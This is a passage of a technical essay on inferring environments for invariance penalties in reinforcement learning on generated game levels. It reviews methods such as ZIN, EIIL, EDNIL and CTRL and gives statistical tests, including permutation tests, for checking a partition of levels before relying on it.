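The first condition means that no partition based on $Z$ can make the stable features look unstable. The second means that for every spurious feature, some partition based on $Z$ shows that it is unstable. Under some further assumptions, *ZIN* proves that the method finds the stable features if both conditions hold, and that it fails if either is violated. The proofs cover selecting among given features and linear combinations of them, but not a network that learns its features from pixels.

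Letting an algorithm assign each level to an environment separately violates the first condition, because the algorithm can put every failure of the ledge in one environment, as EIIL did with the wrong reference model. Grouping by outcome has the same flaw.

The tests in *ZIN* show how much the choice of information matters. One task was to recognise smiling faces in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. The algorithm didn't see the gender labels, but it could use other descriptions of each face, such as "young" or "eyeglasses". With one description, accuracy in the worst test group was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. With four it was 63.5%, and with seven 67.3%. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%. In a task of identifying land cover from satellite data, location worked better than climate (66.1% against 62.5%). Climate partly determines what grows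 in a place, so it violates the first condition.

These rankings are not settled. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, repeated the face task and got 72.4% for EIIL and 60.3% for ZIN in the worst group, reversing the earlier order. Their version gave EIIL the seven descriptions as well. It is also hard to tell how much of a difference comes from the inferred environments and how much from the penalty. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) therefore compares training objectives on identical environment assignments.

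Game levels come with several kinds of extra information, and the two conditions give a way to judge them:

| Information | Which shortcuts it can expose | When it makes stable features look unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | None, if the rule is simple (such as odd and even seeds) | When the rule can place each seed separately |
| Theme | Those whose reliability differs between themes | When the theme itself changes the right action |
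| Time step | Those that work only early or late in a level | When the return depends on the time left and the features don't show it |
| Layout statistics, such as the number of sections or enemies | Those that fail in, for example, longer levels | When the statistic changes the return but the relevant part of the level is off the screen |

The seed can't satisfy both conditions, because a simple rule for grouping levels by seed produces random groups, and a flexible rule amounts to assigning levels to groups freely. The other three can work. They are safer when the agent imitates an expert than when it predicts returns, because the same picture can lead to different returns in a long level and a short one.

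The designer therefore still needs some idea of what might mislead the agent, but it can be less exact than for grouping the levels by hand. The designer only needs to supply the theme, the number of enemies and the number of sections, and let the algorithm find the combination that matters.

### The same limit in later methods

The same problem arises with graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two environments. One part of each graph disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while another part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In the pooled data both parts disagree 20% of the time, so an algorithm can't tell them apart.

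The experiments used artificial graphs with three classes, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. When the stable part was the stronger predictor, EIIL scored 77.0% and ordinary training 77.3%. When the spurious part was clearly stronger, which is the case these methods were meant for, ordinary training scored 42.7%, while EIIL scored 39.7% and two methods that infer environments for graphs scored 34.8% and 40.1%.

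Chen and colleagues propose GALA, which scored 72.5% in that case. GALA trains an assistant model that is prone to shortcuts, separates the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and looks for the part of the graph that stays related to the label in both sets. Their guarantee requires that the spurious relation varies between environments and that the stable and spurious parts never predict the label equally well.

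They say that the second requirement resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*, but it doesn't seem sufficient to do so. In the rope and torch example, the torch is more reliable than the rope in all four environments, so both games meet the requirement and still produce the same data. So the guarantee must depend on its remaining assumption, that the assistant's correct and incorrect predictions separate the spurious patterns. This is again an assumption about what a reference model has learned.

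Huang and colleagues reduce the dependence on the reference model without removing the underlying limit. Their method, EDNIL, uses a network with one output head $f^e$ per environment on top of shared features $\Psi$. Each example tends to join the environment whose head predicts it best:

$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\ell(f^e(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{e'} \exp\!\big(-\ell(f^{e'}(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau\big)}.$$

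The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the examples divide. Three losses train this network. The first makes the heads differ, so each captures a different relation between features and answers. The second keeps the environments independent of the label. The third discourages partitions in which the average loss of the invariant model, which trains at the same time, differs between environments.

On a version of Colored MNIST with 20% of the labels flipped, EDNIL and IRM with ideal environments both scored 75.2% in the hardest test, compared with 63.1% for EIIL and 21.7% for ordinary training. On images of waterbirds on land, EDNIL scored 78.6%, 10 points more than EIIL in the same experiment. EDNIL also worked when the number of environments was guessed wrong, because surplus heads went almost unused.

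The loss that keeps environments independent of the label was essential. On census records in which race and sex had an artificial link to income, removing this loss lowered accuracy in the hardest test from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the level of ordinary training. Without it, the algorithm put each label in its own environment. With a game-playing agent, the equivalent would be one environment for frames where the expert jumps and another for frames where it runs. Every feature would then look unstable, including the gap that makes jumping necessary.

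EDNIL still uses only inputs and answers, so it can't distinguish the two rope and torch games either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not follow the process they assume.

### Assigning levels instead of frames

All these methods assign individual examples, and for an agent the nearest equivalent of an example is a frame. Assigning each frame separately is a mistake, because the theme and layout are the same throughout a level, and splitting a level between environments does nothing to expose them. A search over frames can also separate the beginnings of levels from their ends, or jumps from runs. It also has far more possible assignments to choose from, which makes it easier to find differences that are only noise.

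Noise alone can produce a large penalty. Suppose each frame's derivative is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the algorithm puts the positive values in one environment and the negative ones in the other, the square of the average derivative in each is $2\sigma^2/\pi$, or about $0.64\sigma^2$, no matter how many frames there are. If the frames were grouped at random, it would shrink towards zero as the number of frames grew.

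With the invented variances used earlier, 1 between levels and 4 between frames of the same level, sorting frames gives a false penalty of $0.64 \times 5 \approx 3.2$. Sorting whole levels on a hard Procgen batch, where each level provides about seven effective frames, gives $0.64 \times 1.58 \approx 1.0$. Even with unlimited frames per level, sorting whole levels would give a false penalty of 0.64. Assigning whole levels therefore removes most of the false penalty here, but only a rule based on extra information can prevent the algorithm from exploiting the peculiarities of single levels.

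Assigning individual trajectories to environments is a compromise because an algorithm can separate a win and a loss on the same level into different environments, which brings back grouping by outcome. Procgen lets the designer record each episode's level seed, so there is little reason to assign trajectories instead of whole levels.

For recorded play without such labels, it makes more sense to assign whole trajectories to environments. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) does this for models that predict how a physical system moves, without needing to know how many environments there are. *ConTraIRL* (2026) is closer to agents because it concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Its expert trajectories come from simulated bodies that differ in how their joints work. To test whether missing labels could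 be recovered, the paper grouped single states with k-means and gave each trajectory the label that most of its states received. These labels were correct for 95.6% of the trajectories.

The clustering in *ConTraIRL* relied heavily on prior knowledge. The researchers knew how many kinds of joint behaviour there were, and they used only the joint measurements so that differences in the goal would not affect the clusters. The result shows that clustering can recover a factor that someone has already identified. A designer could do the same in Procgen, for example by clustering levels by the colours of their first frames to recover the themes without changing the game's code.

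### Clusters that move with the policy

Features computed from the agent's behaviour change during training, unlike fixed features such as a colour in the first frame. Early in training, most episodes in a platform game end at the first obstacle, so a clustering algorithm groups levels by that obstacle. Once the agent can pass it, the same levels may cluster by what comes later. A level can therefore move to a different environment without itself changing, and this reassignment can make the penalty jump.

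Keeping the first partition doesn't solve this, because it reflects shortcuts that the agent may since have dropped. *ProME* (2026), a supervised-learning paper, describes the same problem for methods that infer environments with a fixed auxiliary network. As training changes the model's features, the environments stop matching them, and the mismatch persists. ProME instead constructs the environments as part of training. Creager and colleagues had tried alternating between inferring environments and training the model, and found no benefit. They also pointed out that it is hard to make a model invariant across every partition this produces.

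The simplest way to keep the clusters from moving as an agent trains is to infer the environments from recorded play by one fixed policy, using information about the level rather than the agent's performance.

Mazoure, MacAlpine and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL*, let the clusters move deliberately. Their method, CTRL, runs alongside PPO and repeats these steps for every batch:

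1. Pick a random set of time steps from each trajectory and encode the observations and actions, leaving out the rewards.
2. Assign the trajectories to clusters, with a correction that keeps a few clusters from absorbing nearly all of them.
3. Choose pairs of trajectories from neighbouring clusters and train the encoder to make their representations more alike.
4. Update the encoder with the clustering loss and the loss from step 3. The reward affects only the layers that choose actions.

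In the CTRL experiments, agents trained on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number, with ten seeds. On new levels, CTRL scored higher than PPO in 13 of the 16 games. The largest gains were in BossFight (8.2 compared with 5.2), StarPilot (7.7 compared with 4.7) and BigFish (4.7 compared with 2.3). In Miner, CTRL scored lower than PPO (6.5 compared with 8.7). Some of the smaller differences are within the spread between seeds.

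These results support clustering as a way to learn features, but they don't show that the clusters would make good environments. CTRL pulls neighbouring clusters together so that the agent treats similar situations alike, but an invariance penalty needs environments that differ in how a shortcut relates to the right action. If CTRL's encoder learns to ignore the theme, each cluster will contain about as much forest as desert, and a penalty computed across the clusters won't discourage the policy from relying on the painted arrow. The clusters also depend on the agent's actions, so using them as environments for a policy would resemble EDNIL's failure when it sorted examples by their labels.

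### Inferred groups in preference training

*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) combines inferred groups with a penalty in a full reinforcement learning pipeline. The agent is a language model, its actions are the words it writes, and a trajectory is one complete answer. A second model, trained on human judgements, scores the answer, and PPO adjusts the language model to get higher scores.

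They added a classifier to the value function that gives each trajectory $\tau$ a probability $p_\phi(g \mid \tau)$ of belonging to group $g$. With $J(\theta)$ for the usual PPO objective and $R_g$ for the average return in group $g$, the classifier and the policy pull in opposite directions:

$$\max_\phi\ \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_g(\theta, \phi)\}\big), \qquad \max_\theta\ J(\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_g(\theta, \phi)\}\big).$$

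The classifier looks for the two groups of answers whose returns differ most, and the policy is trained to bring those returns closer together. The two updates alternate because the answers change as the policy improves, and old labels would no longer fit them. The Kullback–Leibler penalty, which keeps the language model close to its starting point, is weaker for answers that probably belong to the low-return group. This gives the model more freedom to improve on them.

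Zheng and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared its answers with those of a model trained by PPO with a fixed penalty. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, as judged by GPT-4.

| Version | Harmful requests | Helpful requests | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| Without group invariant learning | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
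| Without the adaptive penalty | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |

Most of the gain disappears without group invariant learning, and human judges also preferred the full method in all three tasks. The benefit carried over to news articles, which were not part of training. The method lost to PPO without a Kullback–Leibler penalty in 12.8% of comparisons on these articles, compared with 32.2% on the original summarization task.

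This is evidence that a policy can train stably while an algorithm keeps changing the groups, but it is weaker evidence that the groups exposed shortcuts. The classifier sorts trajectories by return, and Zheng and colleagues describe the two groups it found as simple and difficult. Reducing the gap between such groups pushes the model to do better on difficult requests, which is useful but doesn't require it to drop any spurious feature. Zheng and colleagues also didn't compare the inferred groups with random ones.

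In a game with generated levels, the same classifier would probably separate easy levels from hard ones. If an agent wins 95% of the levels in one group and 55% in the other, the variance of the two win rates is 0.04, even if the agent uses only stable features. The agent can lower the variance penalty by winning more of the hard levels or by losing some of the easy ones. The main objective discourages deliberate losses, but if $\beta$ is large, they can still improve the total objective.

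Published tests that infer environments from Procgen levels and then apply IRMv1 or V-REx are hard to find. The recent work closest to agents, such as *ConTraIRL*, recovers labels for a factor the researchers already knew about. A designer who tries inference on game levels would therefore rely mostly on results from images, where the right answer for each example is known and the data don't change during training.

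## Testing a partition before relying on it

A designer can test any rule for assigning levels to environments before committing to it. The checks below are ordered from least to most work. Predicting the environment label, measuring a suspected feature and reshuffling the levels need only recorded play and the actions an expert would take. Planting a shortcut and tuning the penalty weight require new training runs.

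### Can the observations predict the environment?

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* tests its environments by using histograms to estimate the mutual information between each input feature and the environment label, then taking the largest value. With two environments of equal size, the maximum possible value is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. A partition passes if the value is at least 0.05. The paper's four data sets, all tables of industrial measurements, scored between 0.396 and 0.626. The 0.626 score is weak evidence, though, because k-means had formed that data set's environments from the same features used in the test.

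Single features work poorly for game screens. A Procgen frame has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 features. With one frame from each of 200 levels, two equal groups and ten equally filled bins, a feature unrelated to the environment exceeds 0.05 nats about 1.8% of the time, so about 220 features would pass by chance.

It is safer to train a classifier on some of the levels and test it on the rest. As with the level classifiers that measure memorization, its cross-entropy gives an estimate of the information, which here is $\ln 2$ minus the cross-entropy on the new levels. A value of 0.05 nats means picking the right one of two environments about 66% of the time. The split has to be by level, because even random groups would pass if it were by frame. Visibly different themes should then score close to 0.69 and random groups close to 0.

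A low score doesn't prove that a partition is useless. In Colored MNIST, digit and colour together carry only about 0.0014 nats of information about the training environment, yet IRM can work well there. The environments differ in how colour relates to the label, but their images look almost the same. The 0.05 threshold comes from a paper that assumes covariate shift, which rules out such cases. A high score proves little too, because it may come from a visible feature, such as a forest, that no shortcut depends on.

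### Does a suspected feature's relation to good actions change?

To measure that relation, the designer can record whether the suspected cue points to the expert's action in each level, then compare how often it does so in each group. In the invented game, the painted arrow is a spurious cue, and its rate differs by 0.30 between forest and desert. With 100 levels per theme, the standard error of that difference is 0.057, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With ten levels per theme, the standard error is 0.18, and the same difference would be weak evidence that the themes differ.

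A partition passes if the arrow's rate differs between the groups and the rate of the wider ledge, the stable feature, does not. It fails if the arrow's rate is the same in every group, as it nearly is in random groups, or if the ledge's rate differs, as it did when the levels were grouped by return.

If two cues often appear together, a difference between groups in one can make the other seem to differ too. Fitting a small model that predicts the expert's actions from both cues, separately in each group, shows which cue's weight changes. This check's main limit is that it covers only features the designer has thought of. Testing many features also produces false alarms, about one for every 20 features that don't differ at the usual 5% threshold.

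### Is the penalty larger than chance would make it?

Because of the noise bias, even random groups produce a positive penalty. Reshuffling the levels shows how large a penalty to expect from chance alone:

1. Take an agent trained without the penalty and keep it fixed. Record the same number of episodes in every level.
2. For each level, average whatever the penalty compares, such as the loss or its derivative.
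3. Calculate the penalty for the real groups.
4. Assign whole levels at random to groups of the same sizes and recalculate the penalty. Repeat this 999 times.
5. Count how often the reshuffled penalty is at least as large as the real one.

Reshuffling doesn't change the level averages, so it can be done without playing the levels again. Noise inflates the real and reshuffled penalties alike, so the comparison is fair.

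Suppose there are only eight levels, four per theme, and the arrow is correct in all four forest levels and one desert level. The penalty is the variance of the two success rates. There are 70 ways to choose the four levels of the first group:

| Levels with a correct arrow in the two groups | Variance | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 (the real grouping) | 0.141 | 10 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.016 | 60 |

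Of the 70 assignments, 10 (14%) give a penalty at least as large as the real one, so the partition fails at the 5% threshold. If the arrow were correct in every forest level and no desert level, only 2 of the 70 (2.9%) would match the real penalty, and the partition would pass. With three levels per theme, the smallest possible share is 10%, so no result could pass.

Shuffling individual frames instead of whole levels would give the wrong answer. Suppose each of the eight levels contributes 50 frames, and the arrow is correct in either all of a level's frames or none. Shuffling the 400 frames spreads each level over both groups, so the average variance falls to 0.0006. By that standard, even the most balanced assignment of whole levels, 3 and 2, gives a difference in success rates more than five standard deviations from zero. All 70 assignments, including the harmless ones, would therefore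 appear to show a real difference.

*Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) measured a milder form of this error. In its simulations, standard tests that ignored the clusters rejected a true null hypothesis up to 14.2% of the time instead of 5%. Permutation tests that accounted for the clusters had a rate much closer to 5%.

The levels also have to be interchangeable. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) explains that when an experiment assigns whole clusters, only clusters of the same size can be swapped, so step 1 records the same number of episodes for each level. If some levels vary much more than others, *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) offers an adjusted threshold. If one theme has longer levels, the designer can limit the reshuffling to cells of levels with the same number of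 sections. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) shows that a test that permutes only within such cells remains valid even when the cells differ.

Reshuffling can't test every partition. With one level per environment, every reshuffle gives the same penalty. Inferred environments pass almost automatically, because the algorithm chose them to make the penalty large. For those, the designer should infer a rule for assigning levels to environments from half of the levels and test it on the other half. The test also doesn't work with an agent that has memorised its levels, since its penalty would be near zero under every assignment. Passing shows only that the groups differ, and they may differ only in difficulty.

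### Does the penalty remove a planted shortcut?

A designer can test a partition by planting a shortcut, because the correct result is then known. For example, a program could draw a coloured mark on the side of the correct action in 90% of the forest levels and 70% of the desert levels, then put it on the wrong side in every test level. The mark's reliability should depend on a property of the levels, such as the theme, not on the groups being tested. If it were set separately for each group, even a random partition would expose the shortcut, and the experiment would test only the penalty and the optimiser.

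Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, ran this kind of test on text classification. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **From the label.** They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the". It matched the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other.
- **From a hidden common cause.** A hidden variable influenced the label, and the inserted word tracked that variable with 1% errors in one environment and 10% in the other.
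- **By selection.** They inserted nothing, but chose texts so that a property such as length or star rating matched the label in 70% or 90% of them.

In the test data, the shortcut always pointed the wrong way. The table shows test accuracy in percent, first for ordinary training and then for IRM.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews (helpful or not) | News articles (four topics) | Film plots (thriller or romance) |
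|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases. On data with the same shortcut as in training, it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points, as expected when a model gives up a useful cue. Grunenwald and colleagues also varied how much the shortcut's reliability differed between the two environments. Even a small difference often helped, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

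These results show what the penalty can do under good conditions. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, using training sets of 70,000 to about 101,000 texts. A game-playing network can memorise far more. They also chose the penalty weight by accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, which a designer who doesn't know the shortcut can't do. The results for a hidden common cause are less certain than the others, because in the search for the penalty weight, ordinary training beat IRM in all 12 combinations of data set and label noise for that kind of shortcut.

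Another of their experiments shows how a single average can hide opposite effects. They put one actor's name mostly into positive film reviews and another's mostly into negative ones. A misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points with ordinary training and by only 4.9 with a penalty weight of 100. But the 4.9 is the average of a 14.8-point loss on negative reviews and a 5.1-point gain on positive ones, so the penalty had reversed the shortcut's effect on positive reviews. In a game, the designer should therefore measure the planted mark's effect separately for each action.

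Two controls make the result easier to interpret. The first is a mark equally reliable in both themes. The penalty shouldn't help there, and if it does, something other than invariance is responsible. The second is an agent trained without the mark, which shows how much improvement is possible. Zhou and colleagues ran the second control on coloured digits by training a model on grey images. With 500 training images, it reached 82% accuracy, compared with 72% for IRM and 69% for ordinary training, so IRM recovered only 3 of the 13 points lost to the shortcut.

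A partition can pass this check without exposing the game's natural shortcuts. Grunenwald and colleagues describe earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when researchers built them to differ in a known bias.

### Does the penalty beat a tuned agent without one?

The last check compares test returns, and its result depends on how the designer chooses the penalty weight and other hyperparameters. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much this choice matters by comparing three ways to make it. The study used its own software, DomainBed, to train nine methods on seven image collections. Each method was trained with 20 random hyperparameter settings per test environment, and the whole study was repeated three times. The table shows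 test accuracy in percent.

| Data used to choose the settings | IRM, Colored MNIST | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, all seven | Ordinary training, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training environments | 51.8 | 52.0 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 36.3 | 34.2 | 62.9 | 63.8 |
| Images from the test environment | 70.2 | 58.5 | 69.2 | 68.9 |

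On Colored MNIST, IRM had a large advantage only when its settings were chosen using data from the test environment. Unused images from the training environments contain the same shortcut, so validating on them favours settings that keep it. Holding out a whole environment should help, but Colored MNIST has only two for training, and the penalty needs at least two after one is held out. A designer who wants to hold out a theme therefore needs at least two others for training, plus another for the final test.

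On average, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three rules. The published version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), extended the comparison to 14 methods with the same result, and also notes that many methods can match ordinary training because the search can set their penalty to zero. The designer should therefore report the chosen penalty weight. If it is close to zero, the partition probably contributed nothing.

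Recent work hasn't settled how to choose hyperparameters. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule for choosing them with held-out training environments, using ordinary image classifiers without an invariance penalty. The rule kept the 16 best of 64 settings by ordinary validation, then picked the one with the highest and most even accuracy on the held-out environments. Zaveri fixed the rule before trying it on two new image collections. Compared with ordinary validation, the rule gained 0.097 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960, and did better in only five of 14 test environments. One possible reason is that each trial model trains on one environment fewer than the final model. The rule also requires more computation, since every setting needs a separate training run for each held-out environment.

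*Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that choosing settings with some data from the test environment is more realistic, because few people would deploy a model without trying it there first. A designer who controls the level generator can often do this, for example by setting aside some levels with an unusual theme for choosing the settings and keeping levels with yet another theme for the final score. As in DomainBed, the designer should evaluate each setting only once on the levels used for choosing, at the end of training.

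Ordinary training is a hard baseline to beat. On PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (June 2026) reports 83.8% for ordinary training and 81.1% for IRM. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) notes that ensembles and averaged networks generally do better than ordinary training on such benchmarks, so an ensemble trained without any partition would be a useful second baseline for game levels.

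Both agents also need several training seeds. In Zaveri's test, the better of the two rules changed from seed to seed in 11 of the 14 test environments. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, prediction error on simulated jet-engine data fell from 111.48 without a penalty to 107.60 at the best weight, with one seed per setting. Over five seeds, the error at the best weight averaged 108.74, so part of the apparent gain was luck.

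### From symptoms to the next check

Problems during training can also be a sign of a poor partition. If training returns fall, it helps to distinguish two of the failure modes in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022). The model may underfit the training set, or its features may not separate the classes in the test set. To check for the second problem, the designer can freeze the agent's features and train a new final layer on expert play from the test levels. If that layer can't predict the expert's actions, the features lack something the agent needs.

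| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty near zero from the start | The groups hardly differ; the agent has memorised its levels; with IRMv1, an untrained network's outputs are still close to zero | Repeat the reshuffling test with a partly trained agent, then measure the suspected feature in each group |
| Penalty that never falls | Too few levels per group; unequal difficulty; groups that need different actions; a penalty weight that is too low | Reshuffle the levels. If the real penalty is typical, enlarge the groups. If it is unusually large, balance difficulty and measure the stable features |
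| Lower training return with no test gain | The penalty suppresses useful features; the test levels contain the same shortcut as the training levels | Train a new final layer on the frozen features, try lower weights on a planted shortcut, and test on a held-out theme |
| Large differences between seeds | Few independent levels; a different random grouping in each run; unstable training even without the penalty | Fix the groups, run several seeds with and without the penalty, and compare the spreads |
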